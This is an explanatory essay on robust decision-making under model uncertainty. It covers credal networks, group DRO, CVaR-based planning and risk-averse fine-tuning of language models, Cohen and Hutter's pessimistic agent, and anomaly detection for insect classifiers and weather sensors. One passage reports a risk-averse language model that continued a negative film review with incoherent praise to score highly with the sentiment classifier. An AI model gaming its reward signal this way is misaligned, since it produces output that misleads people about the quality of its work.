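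A credal network works with ranges like these. It stores a set of probability distributions for each variable, where an ordinary network stores one, and it returns a range of answers. If a doctor would treat any patient with more than a 5 percent chance of the disease, a range of 8 to 32 percent is enough to decide on treatment. If the threshold is 20 percent, the range includes values on both sides of it, and the patient needs another test. Exact answers generally take too much computation in large credal networks, although Dietterich cites an efficient algorithm for restricted kinds.

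A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the disease's frequency as uncertain and assigns probabilities to its possible values. A program draws many samples of the frequency that fit the patients seen so far and computes how much the resulting answers vary. A cautious doctor can base the decision on the bad end of that range, for example by using CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases. This method has no adversary, so far-fetched frequencies have very little influence. But someone has to choose the probabilities for the frequencies, and that choice can also be wrong.

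The address also describes work by Adnan Darwiche and collaborators on diagnosis. A program that can order tests usually orders the one with the highest expected value of information. Theirs orders the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that further tests would not change. It uses the same-decision probability, which is the chance that further observations would leave the decision the same. Say that a patient has a 30 percent chance of the disease, the doctor treats above 20 percent, and one more test like the first is available. The test has a 66 percent chance of coming out negative, which would lower the probability of disease to under 5 percent and reverse the decision. The same-decision probability is only 34 percent, so the doctor should order the test. This method guards against missing observations, but it assumes the model's probabilities are correct, so errors in them would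 also make the 34 percent wrong.

Engineers can also apply credal sets to neural networks by training several and keeping the whole range of probabilities they assign. This is called a credal ensemble. The range is only as wide as the networks' disagreement, so it will be narrow if they all learned the same mistake from the same data.

### Adversaries in the training of deep networks

The approach has since been used mostly in deep learning. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer. In adversarial training, an algorithm finds the small change to each training picture that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to do well on the changed picture. *Understanding Adversarial Training* explained this procedure as robust optimization. Usually each picture has its own limit on how much it can be changed, an arrangement that the support vector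 machine theorem showed to be very conservative.

Language models need a variant of adversarial training because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Trainers instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and train the model to prefer a desired response over an undesired one despite the perturbation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second adversary that gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst, within a limit on how far the weighting may depart from the original.

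Reweighting is the basis of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It looks for the model whose loss is smallest under the worst distribution in some set:

min over models of [max over distributions Q in the set of the average loss under Q]

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the adversary a set of choices that people can understand. They divided the training data into groups and let the adversary mix the groups in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so no mixture has a higher loss than the worst group alone. Training therefore minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

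One of their tests, Waterbirds, pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land, so a classifier can label nearly all of them correctly from the background alone. In another test, the classifier has to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), where blond men are rare. In the third, MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" are misleading clues.

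| Accuracy on new data (percent) | Plain training, average | Plain training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO stopped early, worst group | Group DRO stopped early, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

Group DRO with the usual settings did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. A large network can fit every training example, including those in the rarest group, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and the adversary has no high-loss group to exploit. The failures appear only on new data. Stopping the training early prevents the perfect fit, and so does a much stronger weight penalty (10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds). The network then gets some training examples wrong, and the training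 objective determines which ones. Plain training stopped early fit the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7 percent.

Regularization and robustness were the same thing for the linear support vector machine, but here they are separate, and most of the gain depended on using both.

### Plain training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a harder test of such methods. Each of its seven datasets contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all the domains but one and tested them on the one left out. They compared plain training with eight specialised methods, including group DRO, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

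Plain training performed as well as the best methods across the datasets and beat the best published results on several of them. On PACS, the dataset with the four styles above, it scored 85.7 percent, while the best published result was 84.5. Much of the earlier apparent progress had come from inconsistent comparisons. Most earlier work on PACS had used smaller networks, and some papers did not explain how they chose their settings and may have used the test data to do it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

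Later results have narrowed this finding but not overturned it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages over four datasets for the same type of network. Plain training reaches 59.8 percent, and eight specialised methods range from 51.1 to 61.9. Only three of them beat plain training, and plain training of a different type of network also reaches 61.9. Small advantages can also disappear when methods are rerun. CORAL, a method that aligns the statistics of different domains, led plain training by 1.5 points in one benchmark's figures for TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both, CORAL trailed by more than 7 points.

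These results don't contradict the large gains on Waterbirds, because the training data differed. The Waterbirds training data included 56 waterbirds on land, and group DRO gave them more weight. The PACS training data includes nothing from the left-out domain, and an adversary that can only reweight photographs, paintings and cartoons can't produce a sketch. Group DRO therefore protects against a change in proportions, which is a known unknown, but can't be expected to protect against a kind of data that was absent from training.

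### Groups in language model training

Researchers have since applied group DRO to language models. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses it to reduce bias, with groups such as sentences that contain gendered language or mention religion. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a version for preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. This version gives more weight to groups that have had high losses, with a correction so that small groups aren't disadvantaged.

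Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, removed the need for anyone to define groups. Their system records how often a model solves each problem, sorts the problems into groups by success rate, and updates the groups as the model improves. In one version, the adversary gives more weight to groups with high losses. A second version gives harder problems more attempts while keeping the total fixed. Over three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two versions raised the share of mathematical problems solved at least once in eight tries by an average of 10.6 and 10.1 percent relative to the standard method.

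That gain is useful, but it is mostly evidence that the adversary makes training more efficient by directing it to problems the model hasn't mastered yet. The experiment doesn't test whether the model does better on kinds of problems missing from its training.

### Too pessimistic, or pessimistic about the wrong things?

Critics of planning for the worst case usually object that the worst case rarely happens. Sagawa and colleagues accept this objection for broad sets of distributions, which can produce models trained for implausible conditions, and they used groups instead partly to avoid this. Even so, early-stopped group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points on their three tests. That loss is worth accepting if the rare group is patients with an unusual form of a disease, but not if it is oddly cropped holiday photographs.

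*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a less strict method, quantile risk minimization, which trains a model to do well with a chosen probability. If the training data come from many hospitals and the probability is 90 percent, the method minimizes the error level that nine hospitals in ten stay below, so the worst tenth no longer determines the result. As with the budget B, somebody has to choose the probability.

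Choosing what the adversary may do is the harder problem. Bertsimas and Thiele build the set from past observations, which works when the future varies as the past did. If the adversary chooses among groups of examples, the groups need labels, and the people who assign them must already suspect the misleading clue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested several correction methods with little data and very few examples in the rare groups, as a hospital might have. The methods that need group labels were run once with correct labels and once with labels from an automatic tool, which struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The held-back data also contained too few rare examples to tune the methods reliably. Methods that use explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than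 group DRO, although the study applied group DRO to an already biased model, whereas it normally guides training from the start.

No choice of budget helps with a kind of failure that the ranges don't describe. In the paint factory, each range gives the possible hours per batch. If the mixer breaks down for the day, the hours per batch are in effect infinite, and a planner who widened the ranges to cover that would have to plan to make no paint.

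## Does acting cautiously protect against a wrong model?

Many decisions, unlike the paint factory's single daily plan, come in long sequences where each choice changes what is possible later. Dietterich's third idea, risk-sensitive objectives, is for these sequences. He argued that a policy chosen to limit the harm from bad luck also protects against errors in the model.

Researchers usually describe such chains as a Markov decision process (MDP). Imagine an agency that manages the last population of a rare bird. Each year the world is in some state s (how many birds are left, how much habitat they have), and the agency takes an action a, such as clearing scrub or releasing captive-bred birds. Chance plays a part in what follows, and the model gives the probability of each next state s′ as P(s′ | s, a). Each year also brings a reward R(s, a), a number for how well it went. "Markov" means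 that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the usual aim is to find the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[R(s₁, π(s₁)) + R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … + R(s_T, π(s_T))]

where E means the average over all the ways chance could turn out. The sum inside the brackets, for one particular run of T years, is called the return.

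When results are averaged, good runs can make up for terrible ones. In Dietterich's example, a policy for an endangered species has a good expected reward even though the species dies out 25 percent of the time. A more conservative policy would make extinction rarer but lose some of the best outcomes.

### The average of the worst cases

Dietterich singled out conditional value at risk (CVaR) as one of the best of the many ways to put such caution into the objective. A policy's CVaR is its average return over the worst runs, counting only a chosen fraction α of them, say 10 percent. In his illustration, switching to the policy with the best CVaR raises that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up what he calls a significant amount of up-side reward, for which he gives no number.

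Suppose a policy returns 0 with probability 0.05, 5 with probability 0.15 and 10 with probability 0.80. Its mean is 8.75. The worst tenth of runs consists of all the runs that return 0 and a third of those that return 5. These two groups are the same size, so the average over the worst tenth, which is the CVaR at 10 percent, is 2.5. A second policy that always returns 6 is worse on average but much better on CVaR.

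Now suppose that an adversary may multiply any of the three probabilities by up to 10, as long as they still add up to 1. To minimize the mean, the adversary raises the probability of a return of 0 from 0.05 to 0.5 and puts the other 0.5 on the return of 5. The mean falls to 2.5, the same as the CVaR. The two match because a limit of 10 lets the adversary move all the probability onto the worst tenth of the original distribution, and the mean is then the average of that tenth.

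| Fraction α | Adversary's largest multiplier | Risky policy: average of the worst α | Certain policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.75 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 6 |

The preference switches at α = 0.31. The decision-maker has to choose α, as with the budget in the paint factory, and the choice can have odd effects. If every extinction counts as a return of 0, a policy that cuts the risk from 25 to 15 percent gets credit for the improvement at α = 0.3 but not at α = 0.1, where the worst tenth of runs still consists entirely of extinctions.

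### From bad luck to a wrong model

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this from three returns to a whole chain of decisions. Its adversary can multiply the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) at every step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any trajectory (sequence of states) stays within a budget η. With η = 10, the adversary can make one step of a trajectory ten times as likely, or one step twice and another five times as likely. A policy's worst average return under such an adversary equals its CVaR at α = 1/η, so the policy with the best CVaR is also the best defence against this kind of model error.

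The argument is short:

1. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps.
2. Multiplying the steps therefore multiplies the whole trajectory's probability by the product of the multipliers, which the budget caps at η.
3. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1.
4. The adversary is now in the same position as in the example with three returns, with trajectories in place of returns, and the worst average it can force is the average of the worst 1/η.

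Step 4 holds exactly only if the adversary can remember the path so far, but Chow and colleagues write each multiplier as depending only on the current state and the next one. For example, suppose a run consists of two fair coin tosses with a pause between them, and each head costs 1. The worst 75 percent of runs cost 1.33 on average. To force that average with the matching budget of 4/3, the adversary has to bias the second coin differently depending on how the first one fell. If the state during the pause holds no record of the first toss, the highest average it can force is 1.17. This mismatch is on the safe side, because CVaR covers everything the adversary without memory could do and somewhat more.

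The slides for Dietterich's 2017 talk state the budget as a limit of α on the sum of the multipliers, while the published address limits their product to η. The slides' version can't be right, because an adversary who changes nothing uses a multiplier of 1 at each step, and over 20 steps these already add up to 20.

Having one budget for the whole trajectory keeps the method from being far too cautious. Many earlier robust methods for MDPs allow the worst case at every step, which Chow and colleagues consider very conservative. The adversary in robust linear programming has a budget for the same reason.

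They also ran a test in which a simulated robot had to cross a map of 3,312 squares with 80 obstacles. Each move added a penalty of 1, hitting an obstacle added 40 and ended the mission, and 5 percent of moves went in a random direction. The team computed one policy to minimize the average total penalty and another to minimize CVaR at α = 0.11, then tried both on maps where each obstacle had a 50 percent chance of having shifted by one square. The ordinary policy crashed in more than 120 of 400 runs. The cautious one crashed in 5, and its total penalty on successful trips was about 4 percent higher.

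That is a large gain for a small loss, but the theorem doesn't account for it. On the original map, the robot has no chance of crashing on a clear square. Once an obstacle moves there, a crash is certain, and multiplying a probability of zero can't make it one. The cautious policy did well because it kept its distance from obstacles, and they moved only one square. Caution can help beyond its guarantee when unexpected dangers happen to be close to ones the model already includes.

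### Multiplying zero

Godbout and Durand (2025) explain the general limit in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The adversary multiplies probabilities, so it can affect only events whose probability is above zero. If the true returns include −100 but the model's lowest return is 0, −100 keeps a probability of zero whether the adversary's budget is 10 or a million. Dietterich sums up the case for caution as "Acting conservatively confers robustness!" and rightly places it under the known unknowns.

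Very small probabilities cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose the model gives an outcome of −100 a probability of 1 in 10,000. The adversary with a budget of 10 can raise this to 1 in 1,000, which lowers the average by 0.1. If the real probability is 1 in 100, the outcome lowers the average by 1. People can rarely estimate the frequency of rare disasters to within a factor of ten, and rare disasters are the main reason for wanting CVaR.

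The adversary can't lower the return of the policy that always returns 6, because the model lists no other outcome to shift probability to. That is correct if the 6 really is certain. But the modeller may have listed only one outcome because there was too little data to identify the others, and maximising CVaR favours the policy in either case. Leaving an option's risks out of the model makes that option look safer, and a cautious planner favours it more strongly than an ordinary one does.

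The theorem is also only about transition probabilities, so it gives no protection if the rewards are wrong.

### An algorithm that failed

Chow and colleagues also offered a method for computing the best policy, but it turned out to be wrong. The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the best action in each state. This works for average return because the best action in a state is the same however the agent got there, but for CVaR the best action may depend on the past. To handle this, the 2015 method attached a number between 0 and 1 to each state, representing the current risk level, and updated it along the way. Several later algorithms adopted the method, and other researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

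Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) refuted it with a small example in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The agent starts in one of two states, each with probability 0.5. One state pays 10 and offers no choice. In the other, the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The agent tries to maximize its average payoff over the worst half of runs. That average is −14 with the gamble and 0 with the safe choice, so the best it can do is 0.

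The method gives a value of 4. In the correct calculation, the agent commits to a policy and then the adversary shifts the probabilities. The method reverses this order, so the agent sees how much weight the adversary has put on the second state before choosing the best action for that weight. The adversary's best reply is a weight of 0.6, at which both actions have a value of 4, so the method may choose the gamble, whose true value is −14. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error comes from the order of the two moves.

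Godbout and Durand proved that the method's value for a policy is never lower than the policy's true CVaR, so its errors can only make a policy look safer than it is. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy of the kind the method looks for is best at every starting risk level, although the 2015 method was supposed to find one. They advise practitioners to train a policy for the particular risk level they want.

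The equivalence between CVaR and the budgeted adversary still holds. It concerns the value of any given policy, its proof doesn't use dynamic programming, and it is the only part of the 2015 work that the address relies on. Hau and colleagues point out that the method still gives the correct CVaR for a policy fixed in advance, and that older methods that track the reward collected so far are sound, though slower. The crash figures from the obstacle map also stand, whether or not a better policy existed, because they come from runs in which the robot followed this one.

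### Cautious language models

Researchers have also trained language models with CVaR. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to raise its average score. Here too, many harmless responses can offset a vicious one in the average.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. Doing this from the start would deprive a model of successes to learn from, so the researchers began with models already trained on positive text, used whole batches at first, and gradually narrowed the training to the worst cases. The models had to complete film reviews in a positive tone and continue offensive passages without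 being offensive. The cautious models scored better overall than models trained with ordinary RLHF, most clearly on the worst prompts.

Some of the sample responses are reason to be wary of those scores. One prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". The cautious model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", and got the highest score of the film-review examples shown. It had learned to write text that the sentiment classifier scores highly, even when that text doesn't make sense.

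The theory also guarantees less for a language model than for a robot. Chaudhary and colleagues treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the adversary has no transition probabilities to change. It can affect only which prompts arrive and which responses the model samples. This training can therefore guard against nasty prompts becoming more common, provided they are of the sort seen in training.

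A model trained for one value of α can't switch to another. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes α as an input, so that a medical service could use more caution than a story-writing app. They trained it at five values of α and tested it at values between them. The table gives results for a model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a test of harmful responses, where higher scores mean less harm. The team also experimented with larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B.

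| Model | Average score, worst 20 percent of responses | Average score, worst 80 percent of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On this test, training for the worst tenth gave better results even on the milder measure, partly because the test scores only harm. On the film reviews, the model trained for α = 0.1 fell behind the one trained for 0.9 on the milder measure, by 0.79 to 0.89, but results varied too much between training runs for the gap to mean much. The adjustable model doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand, because its setting stays fixed throughout a response and it can behave as a different policy at each setting. But Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to each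 prompt separately, so their objective covers an unlucky response to a given prompt and doesn't by itself protect against a change in the prompts.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on changed prompts. Its method compares the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model, percentile by percentile, and rewards improvements over the reference. CVaR is a special case that gives more weight to the worst percentiles. The resulting models were less harmful than those from an earlier method that limits only average harm, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, and their helpfulness was competitive. But the formula adds up the improvements at percentiles where the new model is better and ignores the percentiles where it is worse, so a good total doesn't prove that the extreme cases improved.

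Rare failures are also hard to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary sampling gives little learning signal about low-scoring outputs, and trains a second sampler to look for them. If a model produces some disastrous response once in 100,000 tries and training draws 10,000 samples, the response has a 90 percent chance of never turning up. Training then treats its probability as zero, though the model can still produce it. Bad labels are another problem. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that CVaR gives the worst trajectories up to 1/α times their normal weight, and that earlier guarantees assumed nobody had tampered with the human feedback. At α = 0.1, a false judgement about one of those trajectories can count up to ten times as much as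 usual. A method that guards against errors in one part of the model can therefore make errors in another part do more harm.

### Pessimism about things nobody has described

An adversary that multiplies probabilities can't reach an outcome missing from the model. One that chooses among many different models can, provided that at least one of them contains the outcome. This is the approach of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent exists only as mathematics. It starts with an enormous collection of possible models of the world, gives each a degree of belief, and updates these as it observes. At each step it does the following:

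1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models.
3. It sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. This becomes more likely when the mentor seems able to earn much more, and it always happens when the worst case is zero for every policy.

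The main theorem covers any event E, within certain limits of complexity, that has never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, even if nobody has described E or told the agent to avoid it. The proof uses a model that is identical to the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before E happens, the agent's observations fit both equally well, so it can't rule the model out. If β is high enough, the agent includes this model among those it considers, and any plan that leads to E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

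This comes closer to a guarantee against unknown unknowns than anything else in this line of work, and its assumptions explain why it is possible. The collection must contain the true world and the twin for each event from the start. Rewards must never fall below some positive minimum. The mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause E. In effect, the collection is so large that it already represents events no designer has thought of, so they are no longer unknown unknowns in Dietterich's sense. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent whose collection lacks these events.

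The required pessimism can also be extreme. The chance of the agent causing E first is at most (1 − β) divided by its initial belief in the twin. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of one in a million in the true world and one in a billion in the twin. To keep this bound to 1 percent, 1 − β must be no more than one in a hundred billion. The agent then has to plan for the worst among a vast number of far-fetched worlds, and will presumably call on the mentor often. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the belief in the true world, and the belief in the twin rises with it.

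They prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they can't say how long either takes. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Such an agent is impractical to run because the calculations are feasible only when the collection of models is very simple, and a very simple collection is the most likely to leave out the event that matters.

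## Can a system detect that its model no longer fits the world?

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids unforeseen events by being pessimistic about almost everything. Dietterich's fifth idea, the first of his four for unknown unknowns, is less demanding. The system checks whether its model fits the current case before acting, and if the model doesn't fit, the system stops or calls for help.

Dietterich's main example is a classifier for stream insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys these insects every year, and identifying each specimen to at least its genus is slow and takes expertise. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups to train the classifier, which correctly identified about 90 percent of new pictures of those groups.

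Real samples also contain things outside those groups, and the classifier was certain to mislabel them. The team had hoped that novel items would fall near the boundaries between groups and get low-confidence labels, and some did. But a rule that rejected low-confidence answers still got more than 20 percent of the familiar items and more than 20 percent of the novel items wrong. Dietterich called this error rate unacceptably high, and in his 2024 talk he said the classifier was unusable until somebody solved the problem of novel classes, which researchers call the open category problem or open set recognition.

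The difficulty comes partly from the way engineers train classifiers. In discriminative training, the standard method, a classifier learns only what separates the groups from one another. Generative training teaches it what each group looks like, so in principle an item unlike all of them would get a low probability under every group. Engineers have usually preferred discriminative training because it gives more accurate labels.

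### An alarm in front of the classifier

Dietterich's group kept the classifier and put a separate program, an anomaly detector, in front of it:

1. The detector gives each input x a score A(x), which is high if x is unlike the training examples.
2. If A(x) is above a threshold τ, the system rejects x, for example by setting it aside for a biologist.
3. Otherwise, the classifier labels x as usual.

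A confidence rule compares how well the new item fits each of the 54 groups, whereas the detector compares the item with the training data as a whole. A leaf could look much more like a stonefly than like any of the other groups and still look very little like a stonefly.

The group's detector was an isolation forest, a large set of random decision trees. To grow a tree, the program picks a feature at random, cuts the training data at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats this on each part until every training example is alone. A new item then passes down each tree, and items in sparse regions reach the end after fewer cuts than items in crowded regions.

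Suppose the only feature is length, and the training insects measure 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 millimetres. The first cut falls between 13 and 30 in 85 percent of trees. That cut isolates the 30-millimetre insect, so a 60-millimetre leaf, which lands on the same side, needs no more cuts. An 11.5-millimetre insect lands among the other four and needs more. Averaged over all possible trees, the leaf takes 1.2 cuts and the 11.5-millimetre insect takes 3.4. The anomaly score is 2^(−d/c), where d is the item's average number of cuts and c is the number expected in a random tree of that size. An item that takes the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the number of cuts falls.

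The method can miss items that lie outside the range of its training data, because cuts fall only within that range. Without the 30-millimetre insect in the example, every cut would lie between 10 and 13 millimetres, so the leaf would always end up beside the 13-millimetre insect and get the same score. Detectors use many features, and an item that is extreme on several of them will usually still stand out, but one that is extreme on a single feature may not.

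The group trained the forest on the As and Bs in a standard dataset of letters, then tested whether it could tell new As and Bs from the letters C to Z. The forest did better than a rule based on the classifier's confidence, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5 percent of the other letters.

For illustration, the table applies the error rates from both experiments to a stream sample of 900 familiar insects and 100 novel items.

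| | Familiar insects rejected | Novel items caught | Novel items labelled as insects | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Insect rates (20 percent of each kind wrong) | 180 | 80 | 20 | 31% |
| Letter rates (50 percent false alarms, 5 percent missed) | 450 | 95 | 5 | 17% |

Moving from the insect rates to the letter rates catches 15 more novel specimens and sends the biologist 270 more familiar insects, or 18 for each extra novel specimen. At the letter rates, the biologist would examine 545 of the 1,000 specimens by hand, so the machine would save less than half the work.

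False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when novelty is rare. If only 1 item in 1,000 is novel, a detector that catches every novel item and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones produces about 10 false alarms for each correct one. A biologist may tolerate that, but a car that braked for every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

### Choosing the threshold without examples of novelty

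Someone also has to choose τ, and nobody has a collection of all the novel things the system will encounter. In 2018 Dietterich's group presented a method that doesn't need such a collection. As Kumar explains, it needs a representative, unlabelled sample of what the system encounters in use, such as objects recorded by cars on many roads, and an estimate of the fraction that is novel.

The algorithm estimates how many novel objects score above a threshold by subtracting the expected number of familiar ones from the total. Suppose the sample has 10,000 objects, of which about 1,000 are novel, and 5 percent of familiar objects score above some threshold. Then about 450 of the 9,000 familiar objects should score above it. If 1,440 objects score above it in total, the other 990 or so must be novel, so this threshold catches about 99 percent of the novel objects. If only 1,350 do, it catches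 about 90 percent, and the algorithm tries a lower threshold.

Overestimating the fraction of novel objects is safe because it causes extra false alarms but no extra misses. The algorithm counts some low-scoring familiar objects as novel, so the detector seems to miss more than it does, and the threshold is lowered further than necessary. By using an overestimate, the group could guarantee, with high probability, that the system catches the target share of novel objects.

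The guarantee depends on future data resembling the sample. A sample collected before anyone rode a Onewheel contains no Onewheels, so a threshold that catches 99 percent of older kinds of novel objects may miss every Onewheel. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the detector's scores barely separate novel objects from familiar ones, a threshold that catches 99 percent of the novel objects will also reject nearly all the familiar ones.

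A system also needs a safe response once it detects that its model no longer fits. Dietterich told Kumar that there is no universal answer, but "removing energy from the system" is generally a good idea. A car can slow down and pull over. But if the unfamiliar object is a sheet of snow on an icy day, sudden braking may be the most dangerous response.

### Waiting for more evidence

The problem is hardest when the system must judge each input on its own. Change-point detection is easier because it looks at many inputs together. It assumes that inputs come from the training distribution at first, then from a different one after some point. The program uses a statistical test to check whether the k most recent inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the k before them.

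A weak detector can give strong evidence of a change if its alarms are counted over many items. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20 percent of familiar items and misses 20 percent of novel ones. If 10 percent of items suddenly become novel, the share it flags rises from 20 to 26 percent. Between two batches of 100 items, that is a difference of 6 alarms, which often happens by chance. Between two batches of 1,000, the difference is 60, about three times the usual chance variation.

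The test needs about k new inputs to detect a change, and until then the system treats them as normal. This delay does little harm in the insect survey, because the specimens are still in the laboratory and a biologist can recheck the last batch, but a car can't undo its last thousand decisions. Comparing neighbouring batches also works badly for slow drift, because each batch is nearly the same as the one before it, even if the inputs have moved a long way from the training data.

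Not every change matters, either. The mix of insects in a stream varies with the season, and a test sensitive enough to detect a few leaves will also detect these seasonal changes. If there are no novel classes, engineers can often adapt the classifier. Covariate-shift methods assume that only the frequency of inputs has changed, as when spring brings more of one mayfly species, and that the relationship between inputs and labels has not. Domain adaptation handles larger changes by looking for features that the old and new data share.

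### Eight detectors and a network of weather stations

Another detector might have done better on the letters. The Oregon State group compared eight published methods on a large collection of test problems, and Dietterich gives the results in a set of slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Isolation forests did best, the two methods that draw a boundary around the bulk of the training data did worst, and the other five were about equal. The group later rebuilt the benchmark, leaving out problems on which no method could beat guessing, and according to Kumar the ranking held up.

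The group also found that the detectors needed surprisingly little data. Their performance rose quickly until somewhere between 500 and 2,000 training examples, then began to fall. The group had a theory for the rise but was still studying the decline.

Anomaly detection works best when engineers have chosen the features, usually a modest number of measurements with a clear meaning. A project on African weather stations is a good example. The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory runs more than 500 automatic stations, and its staff need to know when a sensor breaks. Temperature and relative humidity are related, so a detector can learn which pairs of readings are normal and flag an unusual pair, even if each reading would be normal alone. It can therefore catch a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

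When the readings from two sensors make an unusual pair, either sensor could be broken. Dietterich's system, SENSOR-DX, therefore scores several "views" of the data: one sensor over time, two sensors at the same moment, and one station against a prediction from its neighbours. It then works out which combination of broken and working sensors best explains all the scores. If temperature and humidity make an unusual pair but the temperature record looks normal, the humidity sensor is probably at fault.

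### Why the same detectors failed on deep networks

Photographs don't come with measurements of this sort. A deep network learns its own features, hundreds of numbers computed from the pixels, and its last layer combines them into a score for each category, called a logit. Applying an isolation forest to the learned features seems an obvious next step. Just before the address, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) still described open set recognition with deep networks as unsolved and reported that rejecting low-confidence answers helped only somewhat.

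In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli, Fern and Dietterich (2022) tested the step on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained a network on 80 categories, treated the other 20 as novel, and repeated this with five different splits. They measured the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random novel image above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

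| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, which compares an item's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own | 0.44 |
| Isolation forest | 0.51 |
| Highest probability the classifier gives any category | 0.68 |
| Highest logit | 0.72 |
| Ideal scorer, trained on labelled novel images | 0.80 |
| Ideal scorer on a network trained on all 100 categories | 0.82 |

The detector that won the benchmark was no better than guessing, and the local outlier factor was slightly worse than guessing. The best practical score was the highest logit, and inputs with low scores were treated as novel.

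The last two rows are "oracles", which nobody could use in practice because they learn from the novelties they are meant to detect, but they show where the problem lies. The gap between 0.72 and 0.80 comes from information in the features that the highest logit doesn't capture. The oracle on the full network reaches only 0.82, so on these tiny pictures, with this type of network, most of the remaining error would remain however much the scoring improved. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with only 10 categories, there was much more to gain. The highest logit scored 0.78, the oracle 0.91, and the oracle on a network trained on every category 0.99.

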